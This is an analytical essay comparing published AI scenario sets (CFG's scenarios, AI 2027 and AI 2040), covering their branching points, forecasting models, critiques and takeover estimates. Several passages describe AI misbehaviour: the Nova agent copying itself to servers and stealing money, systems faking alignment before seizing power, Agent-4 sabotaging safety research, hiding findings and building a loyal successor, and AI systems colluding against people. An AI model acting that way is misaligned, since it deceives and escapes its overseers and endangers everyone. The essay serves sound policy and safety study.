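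In Decentralised Mayhem, the run succeeds and produces an agent that can work reliably for long periods. Competitors hire FrontierAI's researchers and learn how the company did it. Four months later OmniAI, which traditionally publishes its models, has a model that is almost as good. The model is also persuasive and skilled at finding flaws in software, so OmniAI withholds the program that turns it into an agent and adds safeguards against retraining it for harmful purposes.

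Volunteers soon write the missing program. In December 2027, a research collective breaks the safeguards without making the model worse, and uncensored copies spread online. Criminals use them to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. In 2028 the United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of large models, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

Governments enter both endings with the same policy. They have let companies publish their models, and some have begun running such models themselves. In A Bright Winter this policy keeps AI cheap and widely available, while in Decentralised Mayhem it arms the attackers. Because the two endings share an opening, it is easy to see that a government deciding on open-weight models before mid-2027 would not know which result to expect.

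The cause of the mayhem is harder to identify, because FrontierAI's success is not enough to bring it about. Researchers also have to take the method to other companies, OmniAI has to publish its model, the collective has to break the safeguards, and most organisations have to ignore OmniAI's warnings. If any of these had gone differently, a successful training run might have led to a much milder future. FrontierAI's success also comes close to contradicting one of the assumptions that CFG lists at the start of The Plateau, that truly autonomous agents remain out of reach.

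### Taiwan in Arms Race

The branch in Arms Race depends on a political decision. By 2028, the American government has spent two years working with the three leading AI companies on what began as a secret military project. China has merged its companies into a state-backed consortium and stolen American models. The United States has attacked the power supply of China's main AI site. In July, fearing that superhuman AI will give America an unbeatable military advantage, the Chinese president proposes that both countries pause military AI, and ties the offer to Taiwan. The Americans refuse because neither side can check that the other is complying.

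A month later, in Hot War, Chinese troops land on Taiwan. Both sides have automated much of their military command, so retaliation takes seconds and people review very little of it. Drones sink aircraft carriers within hours, and explosions destroy Taiwan's most important chip factories. China strikes data centres in the United States, and the story ends with the Americans hitting data centres in China in return and warning that they will treat any further attack as a nuclear first strike.

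In Multipolar World, China's navy surrounds the island instead. The United States issues a 72-hour ultimatum and China threatens nuclear action. The American president then offers concessions, and both countries agree to pause some military AI programmes. Neutral countries and the EU send auditors to data centres and chip factories, and the EU uses this role to argue for advanced AI of its own. By late 2029 the world has split into three wary blocs.

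Nobody in The Plateau controls whether the training run works, so governments can only prepare for both results. In Arms Race, they could try to influence the choice between invasion, blockade and neither. A blockade could still lead to war if the American president refused to make concessions. He makes them in response to the blockade in Multipolar World, but fights in response to the invasion in Hot War. Hot War ends in the middle of the fighting, so readers learn much less about the consequences of an invasion than about those of a blockade.

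The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) left a Taiwan crisis out of its nine parameters because it classed the resulting loss of chips as an upstream factor. The 512 combinations therefore do not separately represent the event that distinguishes these endings. In its background evidence, CFG cites forecasters who put the chance of an invasion before 2035 at 30%, but it gives no probability for Hot War.

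### The other three branches

In both endings of Big AI, the US government restricts large open-weight models. In The Agent Economy, it bans their release. Europe responds by requiring publicly funded models to be open, and a European company builds a competitive model on a new European computing cluster. When American companies threaten to leave the EU over regulation, one leaves and four stay. In Silicon Blackmail, Washington also forbids cloud companies to host the training of such models, claims that the ban applies abroad, and threatens to cut chip exports to anyone who disobeys. European governments then have no good alternative when American companies begin to suspend their services. This branch may be the most useful in the set for a European official, because it depends on the wording of a policy and suggests securing computing power outside American control in advance.

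In the opening of Diplomacy, a user tells an AI agent called Nova to make quick money, and it copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before its developer stops it. The accident alarms governments, and by early 2029 the United States and China have agreed to keep their companies from releasing more capable models, though development inside the companies continues. Both endings follow this agreement, so it cannot explain why one succeeds and the other fails. In Licensed Utopia, researchers learn to detect deception by AI systems and to correct their goals, and dozens of countries sign a treaty that licenses advanced AI and taxes it at 25%. In Unstable Pause, the newest systems stop reasoning in readable language, and the agreement makes matters worse because outside researchers cannot study models that companies are barred from releasing.

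In Take-off, a few FrontierAI employees begin to suspect in late 2027 that their systems only pretend to share the company's goals, but managers ignore them. In one ending, The Cognitive Revolution, the systems bring abundance and mostly respect human interests, although people have little real control and some rogue AI systems compete for computing power. In the other, Loss of Control, the employees were right. The AI systems wait until they control the economy, the military and the digital infrastructure, then seize power in 2032 and build a successor that pursues their combined goals. By 2196, only 220 million people are left, living in comfortable reserves.

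The text splits into two endings in early 2030, but the important difference between them, the goals of the AI systems, must have arisen years earlier, during the opening they share. No decision in 2030 separates the endings, and a government living through the shared opening could not tell which ending would follow. Officials faced the same difficulty in Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, the scenario that GO-Science dropped from its second set.

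### Two measures for comparison

To make the scenarios easier to compare, CFG estimates the number of operations in the largest training run completed each year and that year's best score on RE-Bench. RE-Bench is a benchmark from METR that tests AI systems on seven machine learning research tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement on the solution supplied at the start, and a score of 1 means matching a strong reference solution. CFG expects scores to level off at about 1.7.

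All the scenarios start from the same values for 2024. For the training run, CFG uses 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, an estimate for the model Grok 3, and for RE-Bench it uses the 0.75 that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 achieved. The paths then differ:

| Scenario | Yearly growth of largest training run | Slowdown factor | Progress on RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Plateau | 2.5× | 0.7 | Small gains, then little progress |
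| Big AI | 3× | 0.8 | Steady, moderate gains |
| Diplomacy | 3.25× | 0.85 | Gains of 0.2 to 0.25 a year until the Nova accident |
| Arms Race | 3.25× | 0.875 | Like Diplomacy until 2027, then a jump |
| Take-off | 3.5× | 0.9 | Gains of 0.2 to 0.25 a year through 2028, then levels off |

The slowdown factor reflects growing shortages of electricity, chips and data. If CFG multiplies each year's growth by this factor to get the next year's, the largest training run in The Plateau grows 2.5-fold in 2025, 1.75-fold in 2026 and about 1.2-fold in 2027. The total increase over the three years is roughly fivefold, compared with 31-fold in Take-off. CFG then adjusts the figures for events in the stories. For instance, training runs grow more slowly after the invasion of Taiwan in Hot War, and faster in the last two years of Loss of Control, as AI systems try to consolidate their power.

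These rates are low by historical standards. According to CFG's own background evidence, training computation has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, faster than any of the five scenarios starts. The rates are also inconsistent with the text of Take-off, where CFG assumes that training computation grows more than fivefold a year, and the leading models of summer 2028 have used over 10²⁹ operations. Even with no slowdown, growth of 3.5 times a year from the 2024 value would give only about 7 × 10²⁸ operations by 2028.

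CFG warns that the trends matter more than any single figure. But the researchers derived the figures largely from the stories, so readers cannot use them to judge whether the stories are plausible. The figures also do little to distinguish between The Cognitive Revolution and Loss of Control, which is the most important branch. The RE-Bench scores are identical in both because RE-Bench tests research skill and does not measure an AI system's goals.

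### Limitations and later use

CFG acknowledges that judgements of plausibility depend on who makes them, that grouping the combinations removed some finer variations, and that the stories leave out most of the effects on particular industries. It also reports that some experts were unavailable and that others who had agreed to help could not take part fully. CFG does not offer the process as a method that others could simply repeat.

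CFG also warns that a month or two of AI progress can change the outlook, and since the stories begin in mid-2025, real events have already overtaken their first chapters. CFG gives DeepSeek's release and the AI Action Summit in Paris as examples of developments after its April 2025 cutoff, but both happened by February 2025. It probably means that they came after the expert sessions of November 2024, since it says it included them without structured expert feedback.

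CFG was less cautious in presenting the results. Its press release has the headline *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*. Five chosen scenarios cannot show that a sixth is impossible, and A Bright Winter, which ends with AI as "just another tool in society's toolkit", is not so far from business as usual. *The closing window for AI governance*, CFG's analysis of themes across the scenarios, makes the milder claim that futures without disruption are unlikely. It supports this mainly with evidence about existing AI, such as companies already hiring fewer people because of it, which is a better argument than agreement among scenarios that CFG wrote itself.

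CFG has since used the scenarios to test policies. For its *AI Preparedness*, published in April 2026, seven staff members independently assessed more than forty policies for Europe, scoring each for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty, and considering how it would perform in every scenario. CFG kept twenty of them. In *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, an account of a grant dated July 2026, CFG reports that it also continued to revise the published material and took officials from the European Commission and national governments through the five stories.

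One of the policies is closer cooperation with countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. The assessors judged it essential in Arms Race, where either superpower could isolate a single country, but only moderately valuable in Take-off, where events move faster than diplomacy. They marked a policy as potentially controversial if three or more of them saw serious risks in a particular scenario.

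However, they tested the policies against the five scenarios, not the ten endings. The policy report's summary of Arms Race says that dangerous crises may push the great powers into an uneasy balance with Europe as a monitor, which is the outcome of Multipolar World, but it does not mention a war over Taiwan. The summary of Take-off describes dramatic improvements in living conditions and notes that human oversight becomes difficult, but leaves out the AI takeover. A policy could therefore count as robust in all five scenarios without any record of how it would fare in Hot War or Loss of Control.

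## AI 2027: one opening, two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about an American company that automates its own AI research. As in CFG's Take-off, the most advanced AI system appears to share its developer's goals, but here it does not share them in either ending. The story splits when a committee votes on whether to keep using the system. In one ending, AI kills almost everyone by 2030, while in the other, people stay in control, though perhaps only a few of them.

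The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027 in April 2025. GO-Science and CFG gave no likelihoods for their scenarios, but Kokotajlo's team aimed for predictive accuracy. The story is therefore a forecast as well as a scenario, and the team has since graded it against events.

### Writing forward from the present

The team wrote the scenario in chronological order, rather than listing factors and combining them as CFG did. They began with an account of the months up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next and wrote the following period until they reached an ending. They discarded the draft and started again many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more readable. Kokotajlo had tried something similar in August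 2021 with "What 2026 Looks Like". He got many things wrong, but he foresaw AI systems that reason step by step in text, training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports.

For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. In the 2027 chapters, AI speeds up AI research and progress outpaces those trends, so the team also built two models.

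The timelines model estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task its best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The model uses METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, which is the length of software task it can complete. According to AI 2027, the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the doublings kept getting faster, by March 2027 AI systems could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person years. The model then allows for the gap between METR's tasks and real work.

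The takeoff model covers the steps from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. For each step, the team estimated how long it would take if only people worked on the software, then shortened the estimate to account for help from AI. In the race ending, the steps take nine months in total.

The team expresses this help as a multiplier, where 10 means that the company makes ten months of progress on algorithms in one month. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress, and the other half, growth in computing power, continues at its normal speed. Overall progress is therefore (10 + 1) / 2 = 5.5 times as fast, which the team rounds to about 5. The multiplier already allows for delays. By September 2027, the company runs 300,000 copies of its best system, which think about 50 times as fast as people and are better researchers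 than any human. They speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because they have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

### The opening, from 2025 to October 2027

The team invented a leading American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent. Both endings share these events:

- **Mid-2025:** AI agents appear, but they are unreliable.
- **Late 2025:** OpenBrain builds record-breaking data centres and trains Agent-1, which is especially good at AI research.
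- **Early 2026:** Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster.
- **Mid-2026:** China begins to nationalise its AI research around DeepCent.
- **January 2027:** Agent-2, which never stops training, triples the pace of algorithmic progress.
- **February 2027:** Chinese spies steal Agent-2.
- **March 2027:** Agent-3 is a superhuman coder. It no longer reasons in English, so people cannot simply read its thoughts.
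- **July 2027:** OpenBrain releases a cheaper version, Agent-3-mini, and announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence.
- **September 2027:** Agent-4 surpasses every human AI researcher. Safety staff find signs that it is working against them.
- **October 2027:** A whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times, and the US government joins a committee to oversee OpenBrain.

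In the September chapter, Agent-4 turns out to have goals of its own. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks and could check honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so Agent-4 came to value progress in AI research and its own growing influence. It plans to design a successor that will serve Agent-4.

### The vote on Agent-4

The committee knows much less than the reader. Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, has found that copies of Agent-4 do some safety research better when random noise is added to them, as though they had been using some of their ability to sabotage the work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover even when its work gives it no reason to. The safety team has also built deceptive models and found that its methods would not reliably detect or remove the deception. But the probes also raise false alarms, and each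 finding has a possible innocent explanation.

The concerned researchers ask the Oversight Committee, made up of company leaders and government officials, to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind, so a pause would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or quickly negotiated a treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes a compromise: extra safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down in one ending and 6–4 to continue in the other.

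| | Race | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | Designs Agent-5 to protect its own interests | Researchers catch it lying and shut it down |
| America's lead over China | Grows to three months | Disappears by December 2027, then slowly returns |
| Superintelligence | December 2027, with goals of its own | April 2028, apparently with the goals its developers intended |
| Secret deal between the American and Chinese AI systems | Both betray people | The American system tells the White House; the Chinese one deceives its government |
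| 2030 | AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons | A coup brings elections to China, and the US dominates a new world government |

In the AI 2027 race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-5 arrives in November and is so useful that the committee gives it more and more autonomy. It wins over officials with ordinary lobbying and good advice, and people trust it more with each month that passes without a disaster. America and China build robot armies, then agree to replace their AI systems with a successor that the two systems design together. The successor serves those two systems and eventually finds that people are an obstacle.

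In the AI 2027 slowdown ending, OpenBrain first takes a smaller step, locking the memory that Agent-4's copies share. The copies then have to send one another messages in English, which weaker AI systems can read. Dozens of outside researchers join the safety team, which questions isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research. The copies contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. The team concludes that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read an AI system's internal workings and had kept this secret so that it could control its successor.

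OpenBrain then trains Safer-1, which reasons in English. It speeds up research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. It still has the wrong goals, but people can read its plans. The team tests training methods on it and reads its reasoning to see which goals each method produces. This work leads to Safer-2, which has the right goals, by January 2028. Its successors become harder for people to understand, so OpenBrain relies on each system to check the next.

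### What differs besides the vote

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors wrote the race ending first, as the continuation they found most plausible. They then looked for the most likely route from the same vote to a future in which people remain in control. The slowdown ending is therefore partly normative. They say in a footnote that it was harder to write than the race ending because the situation at the vote was already so bad.

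A good result requires more than a vote, because the technical work also has to succeed quickly. Researchers need to find a training method that produces the right goals within about three months, using a less capable system than the one they have just shut down. Even then, by the time of Safer-4, AI systems have written most of the tests and safety arguments that people use to judge them. The AI 2027 team calls the ending's technical assumptions optimistic.

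The US government also takes over most of the computing power of the five companies trailing OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%. Without this, slowing down might have put DeepCent ahead. China considers going to war over the growing gap but does not. Some of the executives and officials who control the AI systems fantasise about using them to seize power, but hold back, partly because they fear betrayal. They also give both parties in the 2028 election the same access to AI advice. By then the committee has ten to twenty members, and the story leaves open whether they later give up their power or keep it for good.

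The race ending also includes a choice after the committee's vote. In November 2027, China's leader offers major concessions in return for a pause, and the American president refuses. In the narrative, people's last plausible chance of keeping control comes in December, so an agreement in November might still have prevented the disaster despite the "wrong" vote. A reader who compares only the votes will overestimate how much the committee's decision determined each ending.

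The opening also depends on some luck. The team thought it "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4 scheming. Without that discovery, there would have been no memo and no vote, and events would probably have followed the race ending.

The team considers slowing down a better choice than racing, but the slowdown ending is not a recommendation, and the team does not endorse many of the decisions that follow that choice. It published its own proposals in July 2026 in a successor scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

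### Whose year was 2027?

News reports often treated 2027 as the date by which the team expected artificial general intelligence. It was the year they thought most likely (their mode), but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to have arrived, were later. For example, a forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still see only a 50% chance that it arrives by 2030.

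In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication, all the team's medians were somewhat later than the scenario's timeline, and Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. The speed of events within 2027 was roughly the team's median guess, but they thought progress could be up to about five times slower or faster.

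The team added a note about this to the website in November 2025. In January, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news articles about their newer forecasts still contained substantial errors. The title *AI 2027* probably contributed to these errors.

### The dispute over the timelines model

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) acknowledged that Lifland's update that June dealt with some of the objections, but said that most still applied.

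The main criticism concerned the assumption that time horizons might grow superexponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response to the critique, calls this curve weird and unjustified. Its author had already set the probability of such growth to about zero when experimenting with the model's code.

A simple calculation shows why the assumption matters so much. Suppose AI can now complete one-hour tasks and the next doubling takes four months. Reaching tasks of about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, takes 11 doublings. That is 44 months if every doubling takes four months, but about 27 months if each takes 10% less time than the last. If doubling times keep shrinking at that rate, any number of doublings takes less than 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months in total, so the model predicts tasks of unlimited length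 by then. The limit would still be 40 months if AI could manage only one-minute tasks today. The forecast therefore depends less on what AI can currently do than on how quickly the modeller assumes the doublings will shorten.

The team replied that the model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let others see their reasoning and improve on it. This is a reasonable defence of publishing the model, but not of the curve. Titotal credited the team with being open to criticism, and Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication.

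In July 2025, the team reported that changes to the model had made its median a year and a half later. In December, they released a new model and replaced a graph on the website because they had drawn its curve incorrectly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. These dates are for an "automated coder", a slightly less demanding standard than a superhuman coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

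By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had conceded much of the objection. It said that relying on time horizons had huge weaknesses, because nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder and because disagreement about superexponential growth can lead to vastly different predictions. Lifland also wrote that his median of 2030 for a superhuman coder now looked better than the old model's December 2028. He had chosen 2030 partly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he could not identify.

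The team now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers work twice as fast with AI, and that an automated coder would correspond to working 20 times as fast. He assumes that the gain, which is this multiple minus one, doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the automated coder in spring 2028. Separate extrapolations from company revenue and time horizons give similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this agreement reassuring, but the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

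The dispute is mainly about when the story's events happen. If Agent-4 arrived in 2031, a committee could face the same choice with the same evidence, but much else might have changed by then, including China's position and the safety methods available.

### Grading the opening

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the pace of events with the pace the story predicted. A score of 100% means that a quantity is changing as fast as predicted, and 50% means half as fast. The overall score was about 65%. The team judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, though one of them, that training would give AI systems a basic personality, was already true when the story was published.

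| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Lead over other American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the team averaged within each category before combining them, which gave between 58% and 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The time-horizon score was 104% against a typical run of the original model, but only 66% against the incorrectly drawn graph that readers had seen.

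The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders explained in a comment on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of the speed-up. They had written the story before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks with AI than without it. By the end of 2025, they thought the speed-up had reached about the level they had originally assumed for the start of the year. The low score therefore partly reflects a mistake about the starting point, which still counts against the forecast.

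In the newest grading, published on 16 August 2026, the team estimated that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the story's pace. The team had dropped some of the older predictions, including the coding benchmark in the table, on which the story had been much too optimistic, so the estimate does not show that progress caught up. At 75% of the story's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo points out that at 60% it would arrive in early 2028, close to the other methods' results, but 60% is below the grading's range.

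The team's largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would become as a public issue, though they suspect the survey they chose was a poor measure. They also consider the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", less accurate. The story's estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the seven months they now measure, and they still find its estimate of China's share of computing power reasonable. But as far as they know, China had not merged its AI projects or put all its effort into acquiring chips. Security at the leading American companies was also worse than in the story.

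A single figure for pace suits some of these predictions better than others. It can measure the error if revenue reaches a predicted level four months late, but not if China never merges its companies. The merger matters for the vote because the main argument against stopping Agent-4 is that a single, centralised Chinese rival is two months behind.

The close race among American companies matters for the same reason, since OpenBrain can risk pausing only if no American rival is about to overtake it. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a variant, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind. It also departs from the slowdown ending, in which OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down.

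The grading covers only the period up to mid-2026, which the team always regarded as the most predictable part of the story. It does not test whether a company would slow down on evidence like the memo about Agent-4, or whether slowing down would help.

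## AI 2040: one opening, five policies

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2040: Plan A* to show how governments could avoid both endings of AI 2027. Its five scenarios share one account of 2027 and 2028, then diverge when a new American president chooses a policy in 2029. In Plan A, the United States and China slow AI development together under a deal that each can verify. In the other four, the United States sabotages China's AI projects (Plan B), the leading American company uses part of its lead to work on safety (Plan C), the companies race (Plan D), or governments shut down frontier development (Plan S).

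AI 2040 branches on a choice of national policy, whereas AI 2027 branched on one committee's vote. Thomas Larsen led the project and had the final say on its content. He wrote it with Kokotajlo, Lifland and three others, and they published it in July 2026. They say openly that they want governments to adopt Plan A, but they think this is unlikely, and their individual estimates range from 3% to 15%.

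### From the 2028 election to five plans

Hamamoto (2026) summarises the scenario year by year in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business executives. In 2027 AI agents form a second workforce alongside people, and Congress passes a transparency law that changes little. By 2028 the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget. AI is the main election issue, and both presidential candidates try out increasingly dramatic proposals. The winner takes office about a year before AI companies are due to automate their research.

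In Plan A, the president proposes international cooperation and China accepts. Its leaders have been worrying about job losses, rogue AI, and what the United States might do to them if it built superintelligence first. Chip makers and the owners of large data centres declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other's facilities. By the end of 2029, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Companies may keep running existing models during that year but not train new ones.

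Research resumes in 2030, with almost all of it public. AI matches top human experts in every field by 2035, and regulators then pause further gains so that alignment research can catch up. The careful move to superintelligence begins in 2040.

Since neither government trusts the other, the deal includes a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, China would destroy its machines in Canada before the Americans and Canadians could seize them, and the United States would destroy its machines in Mongolia before China could seize them. Regulators also steer progress towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm that has leaked.

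In Plan B, the president merges the American AI companies' staff, computing power and algorithms into a single project under presidential control. Countries that join an American coalition get access to frontier AI, and the rest become adversaries. Foreign governments cannot check what the project is doing. The conflict moves from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, and by 2031 the president's advisers offer a choice between handing control to the AI systems and escalating towards war.

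Plan C starts more like Plan A. The president spends a year talking to company heads, China and other governments, while Britain, France, India, Japan and other middle powers press for a deal. The talks fail because China insists on inspecting American data centres and the Americans refuse. The leading company pauses, competitors catch up, and the companies resume, using about 20% of their computing power for safety. At that point the team refers readers to the slowdown ending of AI 2027.

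For Plan D, AI 2040 refers readers to the "race" ending. The president promises light regulation, and software research runs at five times its present speed by early 2030 and 10,000 times by early 2031, when superintelligence arrives. In Plan S, the president instead seeks a global moratorium, and China agrees. Governments ban large training runs and research into better algorithms, though people can still use existing models. Progress becomes at least ten times slower, but covert projects keep appearing.

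The president doesn't fully control which plan is followed. Plans A and S need China's consent, and Plans A and C differ partly in whether Americans will admit Chinese inspectors. Comparing A with C therefore means comparing two negotiation outcomes as well as two policies.

The stories also differ greatly in length. In a forum discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a co-author explained that the alternative plans were less detailed than Plan A and had deliberately ambiguous endings. Readers learn how Plan A survives eleven years of difficulties, but not whether Plan S would survive them too.

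### What the team recommends and what it predicts

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project says it recommends that governments adopt Plan A but does not expect them to. The effects that follow in the story are predictions, so most of the text after 2029 is a forecast conditional on the deal.

The difference matters when someone criticises the scenario. In the 2032 chapter, the American economy grows by about 50% in a single year. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, objects to this prediction because he doubts that any realistic scenario includes such growth. The team admits it is unsure of its economic figures, and a government could still want the deal if growth turned out to be 5%. The team never predicted that a president would sign the deal, so the criticism that none would is not an objection to a prediction.

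If no deal exists by the end of 2029, nobody will be able to test most of these predictions. The opening is easier to check because it describes events in 2027 and 2028. Its timetable is also a kind of forecast. When the project began, Larsen gave roughly even odds that AI would automate AI research by 2030, and the team used that year as the default.

Recommendations and predictions are harder to separate in the later chapters. The 2035 pause is both something the team wants regulators to do and an event that the rest of the story depends on. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who rewrote some of the text, gives the rule that the American government makes only good choices while everyone else follows their incentives. By this rule, the American offer in 2029 is a recommendation and China's acceptance is a prediction.

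Richard Ngo, who had commented on drafts, still complained that it was hard to tell which parts of the story were goals and which were there for realism. Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that sorts the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. Zvi Mowshowitz reports the exchange in a survey of responses, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The supplement resolves the confusion only for people who read it alongside the story.

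### Scenario scrutiny

The team presented its recommendations as a story instead of a list because of a test it calls scenario scrutiny, which it described earlier in AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. In this test, someone with a policy proposal tries to write a plausible, detailed story in which the policy makes the world better, and looks for the place where the story stops working. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that each actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.

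The team's own plan failed this test at first. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. When they reached that point in the story, they realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not yet exist. Each country would have had a reason to keep training in secret and little chance of catching the other doing so. The writers went back and added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" to an earlier chapter, named after the American programme that sped Covid vaccines into production.

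This changed the team's present-day priorities as well as the plot, because the verification tools have to be ready before the negotiations. Someone arguing for a pause in general terms might well have listed verification as a requirement without noticing the timing problem.

Another of the team's examples, a law making AI companies liable for any harm their systems cause, shows how much the result depends on the scenario. In the autumn of AI 2027, OpenBrain must either keep using Agent-4 or let its Chinese rival catch up, and the threat of lawsuits doesn't resolve that dilemma. The team concludes that liability misses the main problem. But it accepts that a supporter of the law might find this scenario implausible and worry more about criminals misusing AI, in which case courts could still enforce the law. The team and the supporter would then be disagreeing about which future is more likely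 rather than about the law itself.

GO-Science asks officials to test a policy against five futures that other people wrote without it in mind, whereas the AI Futures Project writes a future around the policy. Writing the future this way makes a missing step easier to find, but it also lets the writer keep adjusting the world until the policy works. The team treats a successful story as a minimum standard, like the blueprint a builder must submit when bidding for a contract. It also warns that writers can overrate a future simply because they have imagined it in detail.

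One reader objected to the question about equilibrium, arguing that presidents often act on pride or impulse rather than national interest. The team had partly anticipated this by allowing actors in a scenario to behave irrationally but asking the writer to give the reason.

### Lifland's comparison of the plans

Lifland compares the plans in a supplement called *Comparing Possible Plans*. The table below shows the figures Hamamoto copied from it, as of 4 October 2026. Hamamoto corrected several numbers after the guide's first version, and the AI Futures Project keeps revising its site, so the table is best read as a record of that date.

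The first three columns of estimates give Lifland's medians if someone attempts each plan from early 2029. Takeoff here is the period from an automated coder to AI that could take over from people if it tried. A misaligned takeover is a takeover by AI systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended. The last column gives the range of odds from five authors: Lifland, Kokotajlo, Larsen, Romeo Dean and Ryan Greenblatt.

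| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | About 3 years with physical attacks, 2 with cyberattacks only | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slowdown through domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
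| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S: shutdown | Not given | Not given | Not given | Counted under "other" |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise estimates, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D. The supplement describes all the numbers as rough best guesses and says the recommendation doesn't depend on their exact values.

The main reason for the ranking is the amount of safety work that each plan allows. Lifland expects researchers to do a total of about a million years of safety work under Plan A and 200 years under Plan D. The gap in computing power for safety is even larger, equivalent to running an H100, a standard AI chip, for 100 billion years under Plan A and 500,000 years under Plan D. But time alone can't explain the ranking. Plan C's takeoff lasts only about five weeks longer than Plan D's, yet its chance of avoiding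 a takeover is 15 percentage points higher. Lifland must be crediting most of that increase to the safety work itself, or to the kind of company that would choose to do it.

Avoiding an AI takeover also doesn't guarantee a great future. Assuming that every great future requires avoiding a takeover, Lifland's estimates imply that, once a takeover has been avoided, the chance of a great future is 58% under Plan A (42 divided by 72) and 40% under Plan D. The team's other major fear is that a chief executive or president uses obedient AI systems to take power.

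All five authors consider Plan D the most likely path. Larsen gives it 50%, Kokotajlo and Dean 30%, Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%. They disagree far more about how bad it would be. In a looser version of the comparison, Kokotajlo puts people's chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D at 10%, while Greenblatt puts it at 55%. For Plan A, all the authors' estimates fall between 70% and 81%. If the two sets of estimates rest on the same assumptions, moving from Plan D to Plan A would raise that chance by at least 60 percentage points on Kokotajlo's estimates and by at most 26 on Greenblatt's. Both would prefer Plan A, but Greenblatt has much less reason to accept large sacrifices or a risk of war to get it.

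The estimates for Plan C vary as widely. In the scenario's discussion of Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of a misaligned takeover at about 70%, Brendan Halstead at a third and Greenblatt at 20%. Lifland gives about 50% there, although the table implies 60%. The two figures may refer to different versions of the plan, but a gap of about ten points is a good reason not to read much into five-point differences between neighbouring rows.

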